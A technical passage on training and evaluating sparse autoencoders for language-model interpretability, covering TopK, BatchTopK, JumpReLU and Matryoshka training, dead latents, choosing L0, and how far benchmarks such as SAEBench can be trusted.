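TopK removes the cause of shrinkage and lets the researcher set L0 directly. Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed better than ReLU at the same L0, and that the advantage grew with the size of the SAE. But reconstruction became substantially worse when they raised $k$ well above its training value, so it's not safe to change $k$ much after training.

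TopK's weakness is that it gives every token the same number of latents, however much there is to represent. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes an alternative, BatchTopK, which keeps the $n \times k$ largest pre-activations across a batch of $n$ tokens. Suppose $k = 2$ and a batch has two tokens, the first with pre-activations 5, 4 and 3 and the second with 1, 0.5 and 0.2. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 1 and 0.5 for the second, while BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 for the first and only 1 for the second. In a trained SAE, Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80.

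Pooling is a problem after training because a sentence's latents would depend on the other text in the batch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the usual solution, which is to replace pooling with a single threshold for all latents. Bussmann and colleagues set this threshold to the smallest value kept in a batch, averaged over many batches. L0 is then no longer fixed, and may differ from $k$ on text unlike the training text.

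In a comparison on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using autoencoders with 16,384 latents trained on a billion tokens, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU at L0 values of 16, 32 and 64. Its delta loss was better than JumpReLU's only at an L0 of 16.

### JumpReLU with an L0 penalty

JumpReLU gives every latent its own threshold $\theta_i$:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

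The loss is the one in the first section, which charges $\lambda$ for each active latent, however active it is.

In the noisy example, a threshold of 0.5 removes the reading of 0.3 and leaves the reading of 2 unchanged. The number of active latents can also vary from token to token. On three layers of Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU reconstructed at least as well as TopK at the same L0, and often slightly better.

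Ordinary training cannot adjust the thresholds. It computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, and then moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a latent's threshold is 0.500 and its pre-activation on some token is 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.501 changes neither the latent's value nor the number of active latents, so the threshold's gradient is exactly zero. The same is true for nearly every token. The change affects only tokens whose pre-activation lies between 0.500 and 0.501, and for those the loss jumps rather than changing gradually.

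The average loss over all text is smoother. Raising the threshold slightly switches the latent off on a small share of tokens, namely those with pre-activations just above the old threshold. Each of those tokens saves $\lambda$ and adds something to the squared error. If $C_i$ is the average amount added and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is how densely the pre-activations are packed around the threshold, then

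$$\frac{d(\text{average loss})}{d\theta_i} = (C_i - \lambda)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

When keeping a latent active reduces the squared error by more than the penalty $\lambda$, $C_i$ exceeds $\lambda$ and training should lower the threshold. If the latent's direction has length 1 and is orthogonal to those of all other active latents, dropping a value of $\theta$ adds $\theta^2$ to the squared error, so the threshold settles at $\sqrt{\lambda}$, or about 0.32 when $\lambda = 0.1$.

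The density at a threshold can't be observed directly, but it can be estimated from the tokens in a batch that fall near it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a window of width $\varepsilon$, the bandwidth, centred on the threshold. For tokens inside the window, they replace the missing slope with $-1/\varepsilon$ for the count of active latents and $-\theta_i/\varepsilon$ for the latent's value, while the gradient stays zero for all other tokens. The SAE still computes its output with the true, discontinuous function, and the substitute slopes are used only to update the thresholds. This is called a straight-through estimator. They prove that averaging these substitutes over a batch gives a standard statistical estimate of the gradient in the formula above.

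A bandwidth that is too narrow or too wide causes problems. If 0.05 per cent of tokens fall inside a latent's window, a batch of 4,096 tokens provides about two for estimating the gradient. A narrower window provides even fewer, and Lieberum and colleagues report that thresholds can then fail to train at all, which leaves the SAE far from sparse. A window that is too wide worsens reconstruction because it includes tokens that provide little information about the threshold.

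The penalty affects only the thresholds. The two matrices and the biases receive gradients only from the squared error, so shrinkage does not arise.

JumpReLU's practical drawback is that $\lambda$ controls L0 only indirectly, so reaching a particular L0 takes several attempts. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues replaced the penalty with one based on the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target, which moves L0 towards the target whether it is too high or too low.

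### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka training changes the reconstruction term and can go with any of these sparsity rules. The researcher picks several sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots$, the last being the full width, and the loss adds up the errors made with only the first $m$ latents for each size:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruct}} = \sum_{m} \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

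Matryoshka training pushes common concepts into the earliest latents. It also discourages a later latent from replacing an earlier one on some inputs, because the smaller reconstructions cannot use the later latent. This is meant to reduce absorption, in which a general latent is inactive wherever a more specific one is active. For example, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a "punctuation mark" concept that is always present when a "comma" concept is. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reviews benchmark results on Gemma 2 2B in which absorption fell substantially, but cautions that the method does not fix every problem.

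### Gemma Scope's settings

Lieberum and colleagues used JumpReLU with the L0 penalty. They varied only $\lambda$ and the number of training tokens across layers and widths.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam, with $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$ |
| Learning rate | $7 \times 10^{-5}$, rising from a tenth of that over the first 1,000 steps |
| Batch size | 4,096 activations |
| Bandwidth $\varepsilon$ | 0.001 |
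| Penalty coefficient $\lambda$ | rises linearly from zero over the first 10,000 steps |
| Starting thresholds | 0.001 |
| Starting decoder | random directions of length 1 |
| Starting encoder | the transpose of the decoder |
| Starting biases | zero |
| Training tokens | 4 to 16 billion |

If the encoder is initialised as the transpose of the decoder, each latent at first detects the same direction that it writes. The two directions can then diverge during training. Setting $\beta_1$ to zero turns off momentum, which moves each optimiser step partly in the direction of earlier steps. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in an earlier progress update that this sometimes helped and otherwise made no difference.

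After every step, Lieberum and colleagues rescale each decoder direction to length 1. Before the step, they also remove the part of the gradient that points along the direction, since it would only change the length. During training they subtract the decoder bias from the activation before encoding it, then absorb the subtraction into the encoder bias at the end:

$$W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + (b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}\,b_{\text{dec}})$$

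The finished SAE therefore has the simple form given in the first section. Anyone loading an SAE from another source should check which form it uses, because leaving out a subtraction that the encoder was trained with shifts every pre-activation.

The whole Gemma 2 SAE project used more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. The Qwen2.5 SAEs are far smaller projects, but the gap looks less extreme in training tokens per latent.

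| SAE | Width | Training tokens | Tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, narrowest | 16,384 | 4 billion | 244,000 |
| Gemma Scope | 131,072 | 8 billion | 61,000 |
| Gemma Scope, widest | 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 15,000 |
| Bussmann and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 1 billion | 61,000 |
| HuggingAnalist, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24,576 | 100 million | 4,100 |
| Arditi, Qwen2.5 7B | 131,072 | 500 million | 3,800 |

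HuggingAnalist's SAEs received a sixtieth as many tokens per latent as the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs and about a quarter as many as the widest. The widest Gemma Scope SAEs may also have had too few tokens. Gao and colleagues found that, on GPT-2 and GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for an SAE to stop improving grew roughly as its width to the power 0.6 or 0.65. At that rate, going from 16,384 latents to 1,048,576 would require 12 to 15 times as many tokens, but Gemma Scope used four times as many.

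Gemma Scope's warm-up, which raises $\lambda$ over 10,000 steps, is too long for a short run. With batches of 4,096 tokens, a run of 4 billion tokens has almost a million steps, and the warm-up takes up 1 per cent of them. A run of 100 million tokens has about 24,400 steps, and the same warm-up would take up 41 per cent. Shortening it in proportion would leave only about 250 steps, which may be too abrupt. A length in between, tested on a trial run, is probably best.

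### Dead latents

A latent is dead if it no longer activates on any input. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. Without measures to prevent this, up to 90 per cent of their latents died. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, that would leave about 1,600 working ones, fewer than the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream.

Death tends to be permanent because a latent at zero contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the squared error provides no gradient that could revive it. Gao and colleagues' main remedy is an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which gives the dead latents a task of their own. It takes the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$ and measures how well the dead latents with the highest pre-activations (usually the top 512) can reconstruct it:

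$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32} \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is the dead latents' reconstruction of the error left by the working latents. The loss gives the dead latents a gradient towards reducing that error, so they may become useful and start activating again. Together with initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, this loss cut the share of dead latents to 7 per cent in an SAE with 16 million latents. The Qwen Team used the same loss, also with a weight of 1/32, for *Qwen-Scope* and reported a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of their SAEs.

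Resampling, an older remedy, periodically reinitializes the weights of dead latents. Google DeepMind's team found that it worked better than "ghost grads", another auxiliary loss, until they multiplied the ghost-grads loss by the proportion of dead latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained their JumpReLU SAEs without any auxiliary loss.

AuxK does not always prevent dead latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on synthetic data and reports that dead latents became more common at an L0 of 15 in BatchTopK SAEs, and especially in Matryoshka ones, even with the auxiliary loss. Many of these latents still activated occasionally, but too rarely to show up in the test window. Window length matters for small projects too. A window of 10 million tokens is a tenth of a 100-million-token run, and a latent for something that occurs once in 20 million tokens would often count as dead even though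 it works well.

### Latents that are active too often

The opposite fault is a latent that is active on a large share of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs both have more latents active on over 10 per cent of tokens than Gated SAEs, an earlier design, and that these latents tend to be harder to interpret. They make up under 0.06 per cent of an SAE with 131,072 latents, but that could still be 78 latents. If each were active on only 10 per cent of tokens, an average token would have about eight of them active, which is an eighth of its active latents at an L0 of 64.

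The L0 penalty does nothing to prevent this because it depends only on the total. Two latents that are each active on 10 per cent of tokens cost the same as one at 19 per cent and one at 1 per cent. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, therefore added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. If $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ is active, a penalty of this kind is

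$$\lambda \sum_i p_i \left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the frequency at which the extra term becomes as large as the ordinary one. With $p_0 = 0.1$, the even pair costs $0.4\lambda$ and the uneven pair $0.56\lambda$. A latent active on one token in 10,000 pays only 0.1 per cent more than before.

Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on layer 20 of the Gemma 2 9B chat model. The new penalty removed most of the high-frequency latents but made reconstruction slightly worse at the same L0. They were unsure whether this was an improvement, because some high-frequency latents may represent something real that nobody can yet interpret, and the penalty may just split one obscure latent into several less frequent obscure ones. They also hadn't tested the resulting SAEs for steering. McDougall and colleagues nevertheless adopted a version of the penalty for Gemma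 3, alongside their target for L0, and eliminated all latents active more than 10 per cent of the time.

A high-frequency latent is risky to use for editing, even if it is interpretable. Clamping it to zero would change the activation on at least a tenth of all tokens, most of which are probably unrelated to the target behaviour.

### Choosing L0

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value and that setting it too high or too low damages the latents. Researchers had long treated the choice as a matter of preference.

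Their evidence begins with artificial activations, for which they knew the true concepts. The smallest experiment used five concepts whose directions were at right angles to one another. Each occurred 40 per cent of the time, so on average two were present, and one concept tended to occur together with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. They then started a second SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four concepts each picked up a share of the correlated one. When they reversed the correlation, so that this concept tended to be absent when the others were present, the four latents picked up a negative share of it. In the same way, a "French poetry" latent could acquire a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter".

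A two-dimensional example shows how mixing concepts in a latent can reduce reconstruction error. Concept A has direction (1, 0) and concept B has direction (0, 1), always at strength 1. Half the time both occur together, a quarter of the time only A occurs, and a quarter of the time only B occurs. The SAE has two latents but may use only one per token. With the correct directions, it reconstructs single concepts perfectly and makes a squared error of 1 whenever both occur, for an average of 0.5. Tilting each direction by 30 degrees towards the other raises the error on a single concept from 0 to 0.25 but lowers the error on the pair from 1 to 0.13, so the average drops to 0.19. If the SAE could use two latents per token, the correct directions would give no error, and tilting could not reduce it.

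Choosing between SAEs by squared error can select the wrong one. In a larger experiment with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 2.73, while an SAE that they built from the true directions scored 4.88 at the same L0. Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but less of it. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, while at 5 every latent was affected.

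Editing through a mixed latent moves the activation along more than one direction. In the example, raising the latent for A by 2 would move the activation by 1.7 along A and by 1 along B.

The true concepts in a real model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test. They average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. Latents contaminated by the same concepts point in more similar directions, which raises the average. On the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 indicated by the test matched the one at which small sets of latents were best at detecting labelled concepts. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

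The result depends on the assumptions that concepts are directions, that these directions are nearly at right angles, and that each token has a definite number of concepts. These assumptions hold exactly in the artificial data but at best roughly in a language model. Other findings are consistent with the result, though. Google DeepMind's team had earlier found that SAEs trained at a high L0 have better decoder directions than those trained at a low L0, even when a separate search then picks only a few latents per token. In GPT-2, Gao and colleagues found that latents became better at detecting known concepts as $k$ rose, then worse once $k$ was very high.

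Whether L0 falls or rises during training also matters. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 gradually from 20 to the correct 11, the SAE still learned the right directions, but when they started at 2 and raised it, many latents stayed wrong. Raising the penalty coefficient from zero, as Gemma Scope does, is safer because L0 then approaches its final value from above.

For a new SAE on Qwen2.5, it is sensible to train short runs with different numbers of active latents per token, such as 25, 50, 100 and 200, and compare the average similarity between decoder directions in each run. If two values look equally good, the evidence favours the higher one. The best value may differ between layers and kinds of text, so a value taken from Gemma 2 still needs testing.

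### Chat data

Smith and colleagues suspected that Gemma Scope's chat-model SAEs were poor at detecting prompts with harmful intent because their training text contained no replies by the model. To try to fix this for Gemma 2 9B, they trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data alone, including the model's replies. They also tried training the existing SAEs a little further on the same data.

Both improved detection by about the same amount. Smith and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning. They started from either base-model or chat-model SAEs, equalised the total number of training steps, gave some latents new random weights to make room for chat concepts, and added prompts that the model refuses. None of these changes made a systematic difference, though they note that their test may have been too noisy to reveal one. They recommend training on pretraining text and then fine-tuning on some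 chat data, because this takes the least compute. McDougall and colleagues followed this approach for Gemma 3.

Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap between its latents and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations with labelled examples. A concept such as harmful intent may therefore have no clean latent even in an SAE trained on many conversations.

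Qwen2.5 users will often train an autoencoder from scratch. Smith and colleagues saw little advantage in mixing conversations into the main training text over adding them at the end, so either approach should work. It is more important that the conversations include replies from the model to be edited.

### Fine-tuning on the model's output

The squared error treats all directions in the activation alike, although the later layers depend on some far more than others. "End-to-end" training addresses this by splicing the SAE into the model and comparing the model's predictions with and without it, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. This lowers delta loss but takes roughly four times the computation, because every step runs the language model twice and then computes gradients back through it. It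 also rules out training on shuffled activations from disk, since the model needs whole passages in order.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, showed that a short dose at the end is enough. He trains the SAE on squared error as usual, and for the last 25 million tokens switches to

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left( \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \cdot \text{KL} \right) \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{squared error}}{\text{KL}}$$

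with $\alpha$ computed afresh for each batch and then held constant while training computes the gradient. Suppose that the squared error is 0.2 and the KL divergence is 0.001. Then $\alpha$ is 200, each half contributes 0.1, and the total is 0.2, the same as before the switch. This keeps any sparsity penalty in proportion, so the researcher need not search for a new $\lambda$. The squared error has to stay in the loss because the KL divergence alone would permit reconstructions that lead to the right predictions by a different route through the later layers. During this phase the learning rate falls from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to zero.

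Karvonen tested the method on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M and reduced delta loss by 20 to 50 per cent. On Gemma 2 2B, using an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, the method matched or beat full end-to-end training at L0 values of 40, 80 and 160, in roughly half the time. At an L0 of 20, it did worse and had not fully converged.

Much of the gain seems to come from correcting one simple error. Karvonen found that a rank-2 correction to the SAE (one that uses only two directions) gave more than half of the gain. Other methods of reducing delta loss gave similar gains, but combining them added little. A lower delta loss after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the individual latents have improved. On tests of the latents themselves, he found gains on some and losses on others.

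The fine-tuning is still attractive for someone who edits by splicing in the whole reconstruction, because it reduces the damage that splicing does before any latent has changed. It uses 25 million tokens, which is 0.6 per cent of a 4-billion-token main run on Gemma 2 but a quarter of a 100-million-token main run on Qwen2.5.

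## Measuring whether the training worked

Reconstruction measures are the quickest way to tell whether an SAE's training failed. They are less useful for choosing between two SAEs that both work, because better reconstruction does not reliably mean better latents. Researchers have built tests for the latents themselves, but SAEs with partly random weights can score nearly as well as trained ones on several of these tests.

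### Reading a sparsity-fidelity curve

A sparsity-fidelity curve plots reconstruction error, measured as delta loss or FVU, against L0 for several SAEs of the same width. Lieberum and colleagues produced theirs by changing only the penalty coefficient $\lambda$, so every point on a curve is a separately trained SAE. The best curves are closest to the bottom left corner.

A reconstruction error means little without the L0, because more active latents nearly always reduce the error. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, includes principal component analysis (PCA) as a baseline, which re-expresses data along perpendicular directions. PCA reconstructs the activations of Gemma 2 2B perfectly, but with an L0 of about 2,304, the model's hidden size. Width also matters, because an SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 by having a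 separate latent for every possible activation, which would be uninformative.

Suppose one SAE has a delta loss of 0.10 at an L0 of 120, and another of the same width has a delta loss of 0.15 at an L0 of 40. We can't tell from these figures which training method is better, because the L0s differ. If a heavier penalty lowers the first method's L0 to 40 and raises its delta loss to 0.20, the second method is better at that sparsity.

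The comparison should also cover the L0 range in which the SAEs will be used. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that designs differed clearly at L0 values below 100, where BatchTopK was best and ReLU worst. Between 100 and 500, most designs performed about equally. They recommend training several SAEs with L0 values from 20 to 200 before claiming that a new method is better.

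### What a given delta loss means

Delta loss is measured in nats, the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would make the prediction equally uncertain. A rise of 0.1 nats multiplies perplexity by $e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$, so a perplexity of 10 would rise to about 11.05.

Delta loss is an average, so a value of 0.1 nats could mean a slight rise on every token or a rise of 1 nat on one token in ten. A rise of 1 nat cuts the correct token's probability by 63 per cent, so the distribution over tokens is worth checking as well as the mean.

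Some papers report "loss recovered" instead, which Karvonen and colleagues define as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. Replacing the whole residual stream with zeros raises the loss so much that an SAE can score high on this scale and still noticeably damage the model. For example, if the normal loss is 2.5 and the loss with zeros is 12.5, an SAE with a delta loss of 0.5 recovers 95 per cent of the loss but multiplies perplexity by 1.65.

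The outliers that distort the scaling of activations before training can also distort FVU. If the first activation in a 1,000-token sequence has 100 times the norm of the others, an SAE can reconstruct it perfectly, leave half the variance of the other 999 unexplained, and still have an FVU of about 0.045 over the whole sequence.

### Site, position and language

Residual-stream SAEs have a higher delta loss than attention or MLP SAEs at a similar FVU, so it makes sense to compare them only with other residual-stream SAEs.

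Squared error also depends on a token's position in the text. Lieberum and colleagues tested SAEs with 131,072 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B and found that the error was close to zero at the first token and rose rapidly over the next few. For attention SAEs, it was essentially flat after 100 tokens. For MLP SAEs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly. For residual-stream SAEs, it kept rising and levelled off more gradually. Delta loss also seemed slightly lower at the start, but it was too noisy for a firm conclusion.

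Testing on short passages can understate the error in a long conversation. Gemma Scope's measurements use sequences of 1,024 tokens, but SAEBench measures loss recovered on sequences of 128. Testing only on English can likewise understate the error in other languages, as the high delta loss on Europarl suggests. Measuring in 16-bit precision is accurate enough.

L0 counts every active latent equally, although some affect the prediction much more than others. Lieberum and colleagues estimated each latent's effect on the score of the correct next token and converted these effects into an effective number of latents. For example, if four active latents account for 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of the total effect, the effective number is about 2.6. They found that the effect became more diffuse as more latents were active, especially in residual-stream SAEs. Editing one latent may therefore do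 less in an SAE with a high L0.

### Scoring latents with a language model

Automated interpretability scoring, or auto-interp, tests whether a short description of a latent is enough to predict when the latent is active. In SAEBench, a language model (GPT-4o mini) reads passages with the activating tokens marked and writes a description. It then receives 14 unmarked passages and predicts which activate the latent. Of the 14, two are the passages where the latent activates most strongly, two come from a sample weighted towards strong activations, and ten are random. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents.

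With this mix, a judge that always answered "no" would usually be right about the ten random passages and wrong about the other four, scoring 0.71, so a score of 0.80 is less impressive than it looks. Smith and colleagues' scores are not comparable with these. Their judge estimates how strongly each passage activates the latent, and the score is the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values, so uninformative descriptions should score about zero.

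Averaging over latents also hides the ones that are active most often. Suppose that an SAE has 990 latents that are each active on 0.1 per cent of tokens and score 0.9, and ten that are each active on 20 per cent of tokens and score 0.3. The plain average is 0.89. But the ten poor latents account for two thirds of all activity, so someone who looks at the active latents on a typical token will mostly see those. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average weighted by frequency:

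$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\, s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ is active and $s_i$ is its score. In the example, this gives 0.50. They describe an extreme case in which most latents each respond to one specific pair of tokens, while a small number of obscure latents do all the reconstruction. Its plain average would be excellent and its weighted average very poor.

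In Smith and colleagues' experiments on layer 20 of the Gemma 2 9B chat model, plain averages showed no clear pattern across SAE designs. With weighting, nearly all the SAEs became less interpretable as L0 rose, and in every SAE the more frequent latents tended to have lower scores. The exceptions to the L0 trend were JumpReLU SAEs trained with the extra penalty on high-frequency latents. These became more interpretable at high L0, and Smith and colleagues could not explain why. The weights depend on the text, so an SAE meant for chat needs weights calculated from chat text.

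Auto-interp is a weak guide to which SAE design is better. Lieberum and colleagues report that neither human raters nor a language model found much difference between JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B.

### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most papers judged new designs by reconstruction alone. It has eight tests:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | how well the model predicts text with the reconstruction spliced in |
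| Auto-interp | whether descriptions of latents predict when they are active |
| Sparse probing | how well a classifier using one to five latents detects a labelled concept, such as a profession or a language |
| Absorption | how often a latent for a word's first letter fails because other latents have taken over part of its job |
| RAVEL | whether changing latents alters one fact about an entity and leaves its other facts alone |
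| Unlearning | whether clamping latents to negative values removes knowledge of dangerous biology but spares other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | whether ablating a few latents removes an unwanted cue from a classifier |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | whether ablating the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |

RAVEL is the closest to ordinary editing. For example, it copies latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still giving its language as French. SCR starts with a classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it partly relies on gender. The test ablates the latents most associated with gender, then measures accuracy on a balanced set. If accuracy rises from 60 to 75 per cent and a classifier trained without the bias reaches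 95 per cent, the score is 15/35, or 0.43.

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of the much smaller Pythia-160M. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens of the Pile, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Running all eight tests on a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about 16,000 latents took about 110 minutes on one consumer graphics card, plus two and a half hours of setup that can be reused for other SAEs.

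Karvonen and colleagues' main finding is that reconstruction does not reliably predict performance on the other tests. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but at L0 values of 40 to 200 they did best on sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. In Gemma Scope's SAEs for the 2B and 9B models, increasing the width from about 16,000 latents to a million improved loss recovered and auto-interp but worsened absorption, SCR and TPP. No single L0 was best for every test, and they suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise.

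Subhash and Josh reached a similar conclusion on Gemma 2 9B in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. They used 113 labelled datasets, some for hard tasks such as telling whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. Newer SAE designs reconstruct better at the same L0, but any improvement in classification was marginal and not statistically significant. A commenter objected that even a perfect SAE might do badly here, since the model may not represent some of these concepts as a few directions at the chosen layer. That is a fair reason not to dismiss SAEs over this result, but it doesn't make reconstruction a better predictor of classification performance.

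Karvonen and colleagues found that many of these scores reached most of their final value within the first 50 million of the 500 million training tokens. They caution that small gains in a score may reflect large improvements in quality, so a plateau is weak evidence that a small training run was long enough.

### How far to trust the benchmark

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these tests, including sae-probes, a larger version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin, who also co-wrote SAEBench, scored the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds to find how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be meaningful. The threshold was 0.008 for sae-probes with five latents, 0.016 for auto-interp, 0.031 for SCR with ten latents, and 0.083 for TPP with 50 latents, where the SAE's average score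 was only 0.094.

SCR and TPP had worse problems than noise. With 500 latents ablated, both tests gave SAEs lower scores the longer they trained. On artificial data with known concepts, Chanin built a perfect SAE and found that 11 of 35 trained SAEs beat it on SCR. He recommends against using either test. Sparse probing did track true quality, but its scores bunched near the maximum. Nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 at detecting single concepts with 16 latents, although the average similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

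This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP were two of the five tests they won. They still do better on absorption, which Chanin did not audit. The audit also complicates the finding about reconstruction, because scores on a noisy test would fail to track reconstruction even if the latents had improved. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, three times each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four, and four of those seven were reconstruction measures. On several of the others, a different SAE scored best in each repeat.

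Neither SAEBench nor the audit covers a Qwen2.5 model, and the RAVEL test works only with Gemma 2 2B because its datasets are specific to that model. Sparse probing and auto-interp are easier to apply to Qwen2.5, but their scores are meaningful only when compared with a baseline from the same model.

### Random baselines

One baseline is an SAE trained on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on random-weight Pythia models. In many settings, auto-interp scores and reconstruction were similar to those for the trained models. This is probably because even a random transformer gives different words different activations, so an SAE can learn a latent for a single word. Such a latent is easy to describe but isn't evidence that the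 model has learned anything.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on layer 10 of Pythia-1B. The trained model's SAEs had only slightly higher auto-interp scores than the random model's, but they did much better on sparse probing and SCR. Tests with labelled concepts can therefore distinguish a trained model from a random one even when auto-interp scores barely differ. The random model's SAEs scored higher on TPP, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that these scores are hard to compare because the random model's classifiers started from a lower accuracy.

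Another approach keeps the trained language model but randomises part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) constrained either the SAE's directions or its pattern of active latents to random values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing.

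Chanin damaged a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one version, he shuffled the decoder directions, so each latent kept its encoder row but wrote another latent's direction. In another, he randomized all the weights and adjusted the threshold to keep L0 the same. He used smaller versions of some tests, so the scores are comparable only with one another.

| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
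|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-interp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder did not change the auto-interp or probing results because those tests use only the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. In the shuffled SAE, a latent could be accurately labelled "French", yet increasing its activation could push the model towards baseball. RAVEL detected the damage because it changes the model through the decoder. A high auto-interp score is therefore no evidence of what editing a latent will do.

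RAVEL distinguished Chanin's fully random SAE from trained SAEs, but the baselines of Korznikov and colleagues did as well as trained SAEs at causal editing. This may be because those baselines randomised only part of the SAE, so the rest could adapt during training. If so, success at editing doesn't prove that the SAE has learned the model's own concepts either, and a partly random SAE is a more demanding baseline than a fully random one.

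### Results that should rule out an SAE

Any of the results below is a reason to reject an SAE, or at least to find the cause before using it to edit the model. The numerical limits are rules of thumb, not established standards.

1. L0 on ordinary text is several times higher or lower than the documented value. The SAE may belong to another model or layer, or the code may leave out a scaling step or the subtraction of the decoder bias.

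2. FVU is close to 1 or above it, after excluding special tokens and outliers. Always predicting the mean activation would do as well.

3. Delta loss on the model's own responses is above 0.5 nats. Someone who plans to splice in the whole reconstruction should aim for 0.1 or less.

4. Error doesn't fall as L0 rises across SAEs with otherwise identical settings. At least one of the training runs has probably failed.

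5. Most latents are dead, or a handful of obscure ones account for most of the activity.

6. The frequency-weighted auto-interp score is no better than that of a random SAE with the same L0 and width.

7. Shuffling the decoder directions doesn't change the result of a trial edit. The effect can't then depend on the direction of the chosen latent, and any disturbance of similar size might produce it.

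8. A linear probe detects the target concept in the original activations but not in the reconstruction. This check should include unfamiliar kinds of prompt. When Smith and colleagues probed for harmful intent using Gemma Scope reconstructions, performance dropped by only 0.002 on prompts like the training examples, but by 0.048 on prompts from other datasets with new jailbreaks.

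## What the reconstruction leaves out

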